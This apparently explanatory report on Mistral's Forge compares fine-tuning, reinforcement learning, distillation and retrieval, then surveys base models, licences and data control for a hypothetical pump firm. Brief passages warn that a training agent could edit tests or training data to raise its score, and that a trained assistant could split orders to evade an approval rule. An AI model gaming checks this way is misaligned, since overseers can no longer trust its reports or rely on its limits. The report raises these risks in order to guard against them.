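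The firm can add cheap orders to the tasks, count related orders together and check records instead of messages. It should also keep some tests out of training. According to VentureBeat, Mistral helped a hedge fund develop its own benchmarks and then trained a model to do better on them. An improvement of this kind is convincing only if the final test used questions the model had not seen in training.

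The ordering software should also refuse any large order that has no approval on record. Training can make violations rare, and this simple check can block those that remain. The Forge page lists enforcement of rules while the model is running, alongside the training methods.

Forge offers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for qualities that no test captures, such as whether an explanation is clear. In RLHF, the score usually comes from a model trained on people's preferences. That model can also be wrong, so the same problems arise.

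### Distillation

Distillation trains a model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The data is a set of requests plus access to the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes responses and the student learns from them by SFT. Mistral generally uses logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

L = Σ KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student), summed over the tokens of the response

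KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they match. If the teacher assigns a 70% probability to checking stock first and 25% to searching the manuals first, the student learns that both are reasonable, whereas a written example would show only one.

The pump firm might train a large model and distil it into one small enough to run on a technician's laptop. Mistral did something similar with its 3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary SFT for reasoning had left the model verbose and prone to endless output, and distillation from a larger reasoning model made it more stable. Mistral also found that a teacher trained on human preferences was always substantially better than one trained only by SFT.

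The student can pick up the teacher's bad habits, including splitting orders. It may also learn less from the teacher's attempts than from its own. In *SRPO* (2026), a model reflects on its attempts and learns from the improved results. Using a teacher's attempts instead cut its score on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, from 64.7 to 55.9.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training an assistant to follow the approval rule could make it worse at French, which would be a problem for a firm with French customers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this kind of forgetting under SFT and RL by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. Scores on unrelated tests hardly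 changed as the model learned a new task with RL, but they fell with SFT. When the task was tool use, they fell quickly once the SFT model approached high accuracy.

The team's explanation is that RL reinforces responses the model already produces sometimes, so it tends to find a solution near the original model. SFT can pull the model towards whatever style the examples have. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

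*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence. The study trained a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma on answers from a large Qwen model. Gemma forgot much more broadly, probably because those answers were less like its own output.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from badly chosen settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of tool-use task with two SFT configurations. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the firm's model would answer about one fewer correctly while keeping most of what it would otherwise have forgotten. In another experiment, on general-knowledge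 questions, carefully tuned SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

This weakens the case for using RL to reduce forgetting, but doesn't refute it. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so poor tuning may not explain their whole result. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT mostly with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the example acts as the teacher, and less often with RL. They found self-distillation less sensitive to the settings than SFT, and RL may be too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a small model's abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

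For the pump firm, the better reason to use RL is that it lets the assistant practise long tasks. If the firm uses SFT, it should try several learning rates and test old abilities along with new ones. Joshi and colleagues report that testing a small sample of the old abilities is enough to choose good settings.

### Do fine-tuning services stop at a proof of concept?

Salamanca was talking about Mistral's own product when she said the old fine-tuning service got customers only as far as a proof of concept. *Ministral 3* partly supports her, since online DPO improved on SFT alone. SFT also gives the model no practice, which hurts most on tasks with many steps, such as the rotor order.

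That claim is too strong for SFT in general. The Baseten experiments used production tasks, and the customers helped build the tests. VentureBeat's own article says that fine-tuning through a cloud service works well for many production uses. Mistral was more enthusiastic in August 2024, when it wrote in *build tweak repeat* that it expected fine-tuning to unlock "a wealth of groundbreaking applications". Mistral still tells companies on its Vibe page that they can fine-tune its coding models to learn proprietary languages and internal frameworks.

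The claim is also out of date as a comparison with rivals. AWS offers DPO, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT or RL on open models. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook* has a recipe for DPO and explains how it differs from GRPO. A customer can therefore get most of the methods in this section without Forge. Any advantage Forge has must come from Mistral's tested settings, its staff and the option of training on the customer's own computers. Training a model for the same customer task with the old service and with Forge would test this, but Mistral has published no such comparison.

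### Forge's evaluation tools

For the assistant, a company-specific test might measure the share of orders that are correct and properly approved. Forge can repeat such tests after every change, in what Mistral calls regression suites. It also offers drift detection, which monitors how the model behaves in use as the organization's policies and users' requests change.

Drift can occur even though the weights stay the same. If the firm raises its approval limit to €10,000, an assistant trained on the old limit will keep asking managers about €7,200 orders. Monitoring might reveal a growing number of needless requests. Putting the current limit in the model's input would be better, because changing it would then require no training.

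A customer should evaluate its model on generic benchmarks as well as business outcomes, although Mistral advertises evaluation against the latter, "not generic benchmarks". In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, anyone judging by the tool-use score alone would have chosen the model that had forgotten far more. General tests revealed the loss. The pump firm's regression suite should therefore include some French, arithmetic and ordinary instructions as well as orders for rotors.

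The suite also needs to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the assistant passes 90% of 300 tasks, the margin of error is about three points, so a drop of one or two points may be chance. Forge can restore an earlier version when a new one does worse, but someone still has to decide whether the decline is real. Mistral gives no figures on how reliably its tools detect regressions or drift.

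### Training runs launched by agents

Mistral claims that agents such as Vibe can run training experiments through Forge. This is plausible, because much of the work suits a coding agent. For example, O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs for their main comparison of learning rates and batch sizes. An agent could start such runs, read the results and choose the next settings without a researcher watching each run.

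There is little public evidence. Salamanca gave no results at the launch in March 2026, and no title in Mistral AI's news feed from then until 24 August 2026 mentions the subject. Mistral hasn't shown a customer's model that an agent trained, or compared an agent's choice of settings with a researcher's.

The pump firm would also have to tell the agent what counts as a good run. An agent told to maximize the tool-use score would pick the settings that gain one more correct answer out of 97 and lose nine points elsewhere. If it can also edit the tests or generate the training data, it has more ways to raise the score without improving the assistant. The firm should keep the final test set where the agent can't read or change it.

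## Retrieval: giving the model documents instead of training it

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the pump firm can get a correct answer to the Series 7 question without training a model. It prepares its documents once, and software searches them each time someone asks a question.

### How RAG works

1. Splitting: software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used chunks of 1,000 tokens that overlapped by 300, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next.
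2. Indexing: an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vector with the text, the document's name and the page number.
3. Search: the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the software looks for the chunks closest to it.
4. Re-ranking: a slower, more accurate model reads the question together with each candidate and sorts the candidates by relevance. Yang and colleagues retrieved 20 chunks and kept the best four.
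5. Adding the passages: the software puts these chunks into the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer only from them.
6. Answering: the model writes its answer and cites the passages it used, so the technician can open the manual at the right page.

The usual measure of closeness in step 3 is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing vectors works well when a technician writes "leaking pump" and the manual uses the phrase "loss of fluid", but it can confuse the Series 7 with the Series 5. Keyword search, which looks for the same words and gives rare ones more weight, is better with part numbers. Many systems combine the two.

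If the search returns a Series 5 bulletin that recommends grease, the model will probably repeat that advice and cite the bulletin correctly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RAG the default for companies that want answers from their own documents, but warns that it moves the reliability problem from the model to the search. The firm should therefore test the search separately. Mistral's *Introducing Search Toolkit* (2026) describes built-in measures of search quality, including recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds.

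### Searching repeatedly, and very long inputs

In basic RAG, the model has to answer from whatever the first search returns. In the newer form, the model works as an agent and decides whether to search again. Mistral's *Agentic Search* (2026) gives the model five tools for searching the whole collection, opening a document, moving to a section, reading it and finding an exact piece of text.

In Mistral's example, the model has to find total US defence spending over the calendar months of 1953. A single search of old Treasury bulletins returned figures only for January to June. With the new tools, the model searched again, found a bulletin from February 1954, read the table on page 15 and added up all twelve months.

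Mistral tested the product on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings that average 147 pages. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered 26.7% of the questions correctly with a single search. Letting the model search repeatedly raised the score to 79.3%, and adding the other four tools raised it to 86%.

Part of this gain probably comes from a weak starting point, since Mistral used default settings throughout. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 48% and 59% on FinanceBench with a single search, using models with 8 billion parameters. The collection of filings and the grader were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Mistral's 26.7% looks low for a much larger model. Repeated searching is also slow, averaging 71 seconds per question with all five tools. Mistral recommends a single search for simple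 lookups, which would include the Series 7 question.

Another option is to skip the search and put whole documents into the input. The firm's 300 million tokens would fill a million-token input 300 times, so this suits a single manual better than the full archive. The model may also fail to use the text properly even when it is in the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of an unfamiliar code library and asked it to write 200 programming exercises with solutions. They found obvious runtime errors in 46% of the samples, often because the model had called functions that didn't exist. Writing code is harder than looking up a fact, and DeepSeek-V3 is an old model.

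### Six points of comparison

| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Usable once indexed, if the search finds them | Takes many rewordings of each fact, and can damage older knowledge |
| Frequent changes | Replace the document | Train and test again |
| Citing a source | Can point to the page | The weights don't record which document a fact came from |
| Access rights | Search only what this user may read | Any user may be able to draw out any fact |
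| Deleting a document | Remove it from the index | Go back to a version from before the document and retrain |
| Missing skills or languages | Helps somewhat, and more if the model can test its work | Often large gains |

Retrieval is clearly better on the middle four. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its source.

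Access rights may be the most important of these for a large company. Suppose only the finance department may see the profit margin on each pump. Mistral lets developers attach custom fields to each chunk and filter searches by them, so the firm could label the margin reports "finance" and exclude them from everyone else's searches. The software has to apply this filter according to the user's login, because a model that has read the reports might reveal them. If the firm trained models on the reports instead, it could keep a separate LoRA adapter for each department, but this becomes unmanageable when permissions differ from person to person.

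Deleting a document from an index is simple, as long as the firm also removes any copies. If a model has trained on the document, the firm could return to an earlier version that had not, since Forge keeps earlier versions, but it would then have to repeat all the later training without the document.

### Which method teaches new facts better?

Until recently, the standard approach was to use retrieval instead of training the model on the documents. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval consistently beat further training on raw text, and *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the finding. In newer results, how the two compare depends heavily on the kind of training.

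Han and colleagues trained two models on large amounts of synthetic text, half of it questions with explained answers and half rewritten documents. They compared this training with a single search that retrieved 128 chunks and kept the best eight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
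| Stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Medical | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Financial | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Financial | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but by an average of only 1.6 points across all six. Combining the two did best in every case and beat retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 points. The experiment didn't include an agent that searches repeatedly, which would have been a stronger competitor.

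The team also estimated that Qwen3 8B needed to train on about 142 times as many synthetic tokens as the stories contained just to match retrieval. At that ratio, the pump firm would need about 43 billion tokens. Generating them with a 70-billion-parameter model, as in most of these experiments, and then training on them would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations. Renting the chips would cost at least $15,000 to $20,000 at the prices used earlier. The firm could afford that, but it would get roughly what a search engine already gives it.

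*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Stanford's synthetic continued pre-training method. The method alone achieved more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval brought, and combining the two helped further.

Retrieval and training may complement each other because weights retain the gist of a document better than its details. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines systems that convert documents into small sets of added weights. These weights helped models combine facts and ignore irrelevant passages, but lost much of the information in the text.

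Yang and colleagues found a stronger result for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which were not covered in the pre-training data of the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% unaided, 32.0% after continued pre-training on the raw articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after SFT on questions and answers. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two models.

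SFT's lead over retrieval is hard to interpret. Different AI models wrote the training and test questions, but both worked from the same passages. The fine-tuned models also had an output built specifically for choosing among the answer options. SFT again roughly doubled the scores on a set of older science questions, although the models' earlier training had probably covered much of that science, so some of the gain probably comes from practice with the question format. The poor result for continued pre-training on raw text is more convincing because it agrees with the earlier findings.

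### Does learning new facts damage old ones?

Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it more likely to give wrong answers about other things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and found ways to prevent most of it.

They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

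The most effective remedy that still let the model learn was a form of self-distillation. The team saved a copy of the model after a short first round of training and penalized later versions for departing from its predictions:

L = L_task + λ × KL(π_saved ‖ π_θ)

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With this method, the model forgot only about 2 points' worth of old facts and learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA helped little, since accuracy on the old facts ended close to that of ordinary fine-tuning at every rank tested.

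Training on invented names that resembled real ones interfered with what the model knew about real places, while training on random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The pump firm's part numbers may therefore be safer to train on than product names that resemble those of other manufacturers.

When the team trained only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. The firm could also try this with the ordering assistant, training it to follow the approval procedure and leaving facts about pumps to retrieval.

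### A price list that changes every day

Prices, like the approval limit, are poorly suited to training because the weights still hold the old figure after it changes. Retraining every night might take little computing, but someone would have to check each morning that the model had learned every new price and forgotten every old one.

Document search isn't ideal either, because the index may still contain last week's price list, which looks almost identical to today's. The assistant should query the price database directly. When presenting its search software, Mistral likewise recommends an index for large collections and a live connection to the source system when an agent needs the latest data.

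The assistant should always look up the price rather than produce it from its weights. Training can still help by teaching it to do this every time and to apply the firm's discount rules correctly.

### A programming language found inside one company

The case for training is much stronger when a model must write code in a programming language it wasn't trained on. A manual can explain the language's rules, but writing code requires applying dozens of them at once, and a model trained only on Python and Java will keep reverting to their syntax.

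Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested this with Gleam and MoonBit, two public languages so new that the models had seen almost no code in them. The table shows how many of 227 hard tasks the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder solved on the first attempt. Without help, the model solved about 71% of the same tasks in Python.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
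|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Five similar code examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Continued pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Continued pre-training, then instruction transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Continued pre-training did better than fine-tuning probably because it could use whole files and manuals, while fine-tuning could use only functions that came with a description. Even so, it needed just 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. The last row solves a side problem. The team trained the base model, which had never learned to follow instructions, and then added the difference between Qwen's released instruction-following model and that base:

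θ_new = θ_trained + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

This is simple arithmetic on the weights, so it costs almost nothing.

The documentation search may have been bad. Zhang and colleagues removed that problem by giving models a description of exactly the functions each task needed. They used Python libraries that the models didn't know, an easier test than a new language. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 20% of the tasks for one library without help, 38% with the perfect documentation, 48% after training on synthetic examples that passed automatic checks, and 55% with both. Training beat perfect documentation in five of six combinations of model and library. Actual documentation searches found less than a quarter of the functions needed.

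But these models are all fairly weak by current standards, and none could run its code and correct the mistakes. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models that could do both in Cangjie, a language Huawei released in 2024. Qwen3-Max solved 8% of 155 tasks unaided, 53% with repeated searches of the manual, and 74% when it could also run code and use extra lookup tools. Without the ability to run code, the 74% score fell by 20 points. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained specifically on Cangjie solved 35%.

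The comparison is lopsided because the trained model was far smaller and nobody trained Qwen3-Max on Cangjie. But it still shows that a company with a private programming language shouldn't assume it needs training. It should first give a strong current model the manual, some good examples and the compiler. Training makes more sense if the results are still poor, if up to 15 rounds of searching and testing per task are too slow, or if security rules require a small model on the company's own computers.

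A system can also learn from experience without changing the model's weights. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes a system that turns the results of running code into written guidelines, which the model retrieves for later tasks. According to the paper, training is often impractical for private code libraries because examples are scarce and the functions keep changing.

Ericsson has combined retrieval with fine-tuning to generate its in-house Java test code. *Test code generation at Ericsson using Program Analysis Augmented Fine Tuned LLMs* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with a simple prompt invented functions that weren't in the company's code. Retrieval and automatic analysis of the code reduced the problem. Fine-tuning on inputs that included the retrieved examples then improved the match with the developers' own code by an average of 8%.

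### Mistral's own retrieval products

Mistral's later releases suggest that Forge isn't a replacement for RAG, though the launch coverage, which contrasted the two, could give that impression. Mistral released Search Toolkit, open-source software for building the kind of pipeline described above, on 28 May 2026, and Agentic Search on 20 August. According to the Search Toolkit documentation, developers need a retrieval pipeline to base answers on their documents because language models aren't trained on their private data. Forge trains models on that data, but Mistral evidently doesn't expect most customers to start with Forge.

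Mistral's announcement of Agentic Search repeats the sales argument for Forge, that a company's advantage lies in its years of accumulated data and expertise, but offers better search as the solution. Mistral points out that the search tools need no fine-tuning and improve whenever the underlying model does. A customer that trained a model in March would have to repeat at least some of the work to benefit from a better base model in October.

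Forge is therefore better seen as an addition to retrieval, for teaching a model skills, unfamiliar languages and consistent behaviour. It could also make retrieval work better. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) proposes training models specifically to use the passages they receive. Mistral hasn't published a test comparing a Forge-trained model with the same base model using Agentic Search. The pump firm could test the base model with Agentic Search itself, using its engineers' several hundred questions. If the model answers incorrectly even when the search has found the right page, training might solve the problem.

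## The base models, and Mistral's other announcements at GTC

If the pump firm decides to train a model, it first has to choose a base model, and switching later would mean repeating the training. Continued pre-training and post-training adjust the weights but normally keep the same number of them, so the base model determines how much memory the finished model needs and how much computing each answer takes. It also supplies most of the finished model's languages. If the firm sells pumps in Estonia, it should test the base model's Estonian before training, because training on forty years of English manuals won't improve it. The licence on the original weights also limits what the firm may do with its own version.

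On 16 March 2026, the day before it launched Forge, Mistral released a base model called Mistral Small 4 and a model called Leanstral that writes mathematical proofs. It also joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that Nvidia brought together to develop open models. Mistral added a much larger base model, Large 4, in October.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

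output = Σ g_i(x) × E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, E_i(x) is what expert i calculates from x, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives that result. The router learns which experts to choose during training. The experts rarely match subjects that a person would recognize, so the firm couldn't simply add a "pump expert".

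Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) describes a model that uses four of its 128 experts for each token. The model has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token, or 8 billion including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. These figures imply that the experts hold about 115 billion parameters and that the model uses the other 4 billion for every token.

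Small 4 needs about 12 billion operations to produce a token, at two operations per active parameter, compared with 238 billion for a dense model of the same total size. But the design saves no memory, because the model might use any of its experts for the next token. Willison's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives the download size as 242 gigabytes.

The table compares Small 4 with Large 4 and with two models from the family described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). It assumes two bytes per parameter.

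| Base model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Dense | 14 billion | 14 billion | 28 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | MoE | 119 billion | 6 billion | 238 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 3 | MoE | 675 billion | 41 billion | 1,350 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Large 4 | MoE | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 2,100 GB | Mistral's own |

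For a custom model that few people use, memory can affect the cost more than computing does. Small 4 needs at least four H100 chips, which would cost about $8,000 a month at the $2.74 hourly price used earlier. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral fits on one, for about $2,000, although it does more than twice as much computing per token. If the firm's technicians ask 10,000 questions a month, each question would cost 80 cents with Small 4 and 20 cents with Ministral. Small 4's design saves money only when there are enough questions to keep the chips busy.

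Small 4 also combines reasoning, image and coding abilities that Mistral previously sold in separate models, so a firm could use one model to read a scanned diagram and work through a fault. It accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Users can turn off its step-by-step reasoning to avoid long answers to simple lookups.

### Do small models gain most from customization?

Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, argued at the launch that small models have the most to gain from customization. A small model can't be as good at everything as a large one, so its developer has to choose which subjects to favor. Customization lets the customer make that choice. The pump firm could give up some of the model's knowledge of poetry and medieval history in return for better fault diagnosis.

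This makes sense for skills that a large model has already learned from public text, but it works less well for private facts. No base model has been trained on the firm's manuals, so Large 4 is as likely as Small 4 to recommend grease for the Series 7 seal, and both need the same correction. For private facts, the better argument for the small model is that it costs less to train and run.

In experiments by Baek and colleagues, specialization made up for a model's smaller size on mathematical proofs but much less in chemistry.

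Mistral's own best example is Leanstral, a model that works in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check every step of a proof. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* places it in the Small 4 family, with the same 128 experts and 119 billion parameters. Mistral released version 1.5 on 2 July, also under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a training sequence much like the one Forge offers, with "mid-training" (usually more next-token training on selected text) followed by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In one set of reinforcement learning tasks, the model had to prove or disprove a theorem. It submitted a proof, received Lean's error messages and tried again until the proof passed or its budget ran out. In the other set, it edited files and ran commands to complete unfinished proofs.

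Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench, at about $4 per problem, with a limit of 4 million tokens per attempt. It solved 493 with a limit of 1 million tokens and only 44 with a limit of 50,000. Attempts of up to 4 million tokens are affordable because the model has only 6 billion active parameters.

On FLTEval, a test based on real contributions to a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, Leanstral 1.5 scored 43.2 with eight attempts per task and 28.9 with one. Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6, but Mistral doesn't say how many attempts it had. Opus 4.6 is also several versions old. Still, this is good evidence that specialization can make a fairly small model competitive with a leading general-purpose one.

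The pump firm shouldn't expect the same from its own project, because Lean gives an almost perfect training signal. Its checker either passes or fails a proof, however convincing the proof sounds. A program can check the firm's orders this way, but no program can prove that a fault diagnosis is right.

Even Leanstral did less well when it had to work out what people wanted. Mistral had it read code from 57 software projects, infer what the code was supposed to do and try to prove that the code did it. Leanstral reported 47 violations. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported, and the rest were false alarms. One of the bugs was an overflow at the largest possible input, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

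### Mistral Large 4

Large 4 suits customers that need broad ability and can pay for the hardware. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives the number of active parameters as 52 billion instead of 49 billion. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers.

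According to Mistral, the training text covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. This model might therefore serve the firm's Estonian customers better. It also accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

The standard version of Large 4 runs on eight Nvidia B300 chips, and a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, runs on four. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training would need about 17 terabytes of memory, or roughly 60 B300s. Most customers that want to adapt the model will probably use LoRA, which avoids most of that extra memory.

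Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead at release was small. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, it scored 19.7%, against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. KIberblick also reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot planned to release an open model with 67% on Terminal-Bench by 4 November.

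On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Large 4 scored 26 points, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. A company that wanted to start from the strongest open model, and had no objection to a Chinese one, would probably not choose Large 4. However, Mistral AI reports that human graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of blind comparisons.

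### What the licences allow

Small 4, Leanstral and the whole Mistral 3 family use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets a company change a model, sell it, or charge for access to it, as long as the company keeps the required notices. Large 4 has stricter terms under Mistral's Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the standard MIT licence.

According to KIberblick, the Large 4 licence lets companies use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, including commercially. Unsloth, for example, distributes a converted copy, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, under the same licence. However, a company that offers "Model as a Service", directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access through an API or a hosted endpoint, with substantial control over the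 inputs, settings or training data.

The pump firm could therefore train Large 4 on its manuals and use the result internally or sell it as part of a fault-diagnosis product. It should assume that it needs Mistral's permission to sell other manufacturers general access to the model, since most of the information in the model still comes from Mistral's original weights.

The boundary is unclear for products between these cases. If customers can type anything into a chat window in the diagnosis product, they might have "meaningful control over the inputs", a phrase the licence doesn't define. KIberblick recommends asking Mistral before building such a product. The affiliate rule could also unexpectedly affect a company, for instance if a group that sells model hosting bought the pump firm.

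Moonshot requires a separate agreement for its open model Kimi K3 only from hosting businesses whose group revenue exceeds $20 million, though very large products have to display the model's name. Mistral's rule has no revenue threshold, so it affects even small hosting companies.

Mistral says Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and it plans to strengthen the model's safeguards over the coming months. If a company uses its licence to train its own version from the October weights, that version won't include those changes.

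### Can Forge customers start from another developer's model?

At the launch, Mistral promised that Forge would eventually support other developers' open models. This would matter to customers that prefer Chinese models such as GLM or DeepSeek. These may include large Western companies, since Thomson Reuters chose Qwen, another Chinese model.

Mistral announced wider access to open models on 11 August 2026 in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The first is GLM-5.2, which Mistral used to test Agentic Search. Customers can run it on the same infrastructure and under the same service commitments as Mistral's own models. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, describes this as a move from purely making models to supplying infrastructure. Mistral's documentation now also lists GLM-5.3.

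But hosting a model only means running it, and Mistral doesn't appear to have confirmed that Forge can train GLM or any other outside model. A customer that wants this should get a commitment in writing. Training software often needs changes for each new model design, especially when the software has to divide hundreds of experts among many chips. Mistral would also have to choose the data mixture without knowing what text Z.ai trained GLM on.

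### The Nemotron Coalition's model

The coalition should eventually provide another base model. Nvidia (2026) named eight founding members:

- Mistral AI
- Black Forest Labs, which makes image and video models
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool
- LangChain, which makes software for building agents
- Perplexity, an AI search company
- Reflection AI, an American developer of open models
- Sarvam, an Indian company that works on Indian languages and speech
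- Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a platform for fine-tuning models

Mistral and Nvidia are developing the first model together, and Nvidia is providing the computing through its DGX Cloud service. The other members are to contribute data, tests and expertise, mostly for post-training. Cursor, for example, promised evaluation data from real programming work. Nvidia plans to build its Nemotron 4 family on this base model and to release the base model openly, so that companies can specialize it for their industries and languages.

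That purpose is very close to Forge's, but an open release would help Forge's competitors just as much. Nvidia gains if more companies train models on its chips, whether they use Forge or a competitor. Mistral gets to do a large training run on someone else's hardware and to influence a model that many companies may build on.

The model was still in development on 21 October, seven months after the announcement, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Advances AI for Engineering with NVIDIA*. Large 4 is a separate model, which Mistral trained in its own data centres. The members also still compete with each other. Reflection AI released its own open model, Beam, the day before the Large 4 preview, and Franzen reports that Mistral's charts show Large 4 scoring 62% on the coding test DeepSWE and Beam scoring 44%.

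Mistral and Nvidia also announced a joint engineering project in October. They plan to combine Large 4 with models that predict physical behaviour, so that an agent can propose a design, simulate it and revise it. Mistral's crash model, described earlier, is part of the same line of work. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) gives its size as 1.5 billion parameters, which would take up only about 3 gigabytes. The two companies also promise public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models, which would let a carmaker compare Mistral's model with other suppliers' before paying to adapt it.

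## Data control: where training runs and who can see the data

The pump firm's archive contains customers' names, prices and unpublished designs as well as advice about seals, so the firm needs to decide who may handle it before any training starts. Mistral sells Forge largely on the promise of control, a word that can refer to any of four things:

- where the data is stored
- who can read it
- which countries' courts and authorities can give the supplier orders
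- who can stop the service

A supplier can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, if a firm stores its data in Frankfurt with an American cloud company, the data stays in Germany, but support engineers elsewhere may be able to read it, a US court can order the provider to hand it over, and the provider can suspend the firm's account.

### Where Forge can run

Salamanca told VentureBeat that training can run on Mistral's own clusters, on Mistral Compute (capacity that a customer reserves) or in the customer's data centre. Mistral AI's *Services* page also lists private cloud, where Mistral's software runs in the customer's own account with a cloud company. Salamanca didn't list it as an option for training, so a buyer who wants it would need to confirm that training can run there.

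| | Customer's own machines | Private cloud | Mistral's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mistral can see | Nothing, unless its staff help or the customer sends data for support | Nothing, with the same exceptions | The data it needs to run, test and debug the service |
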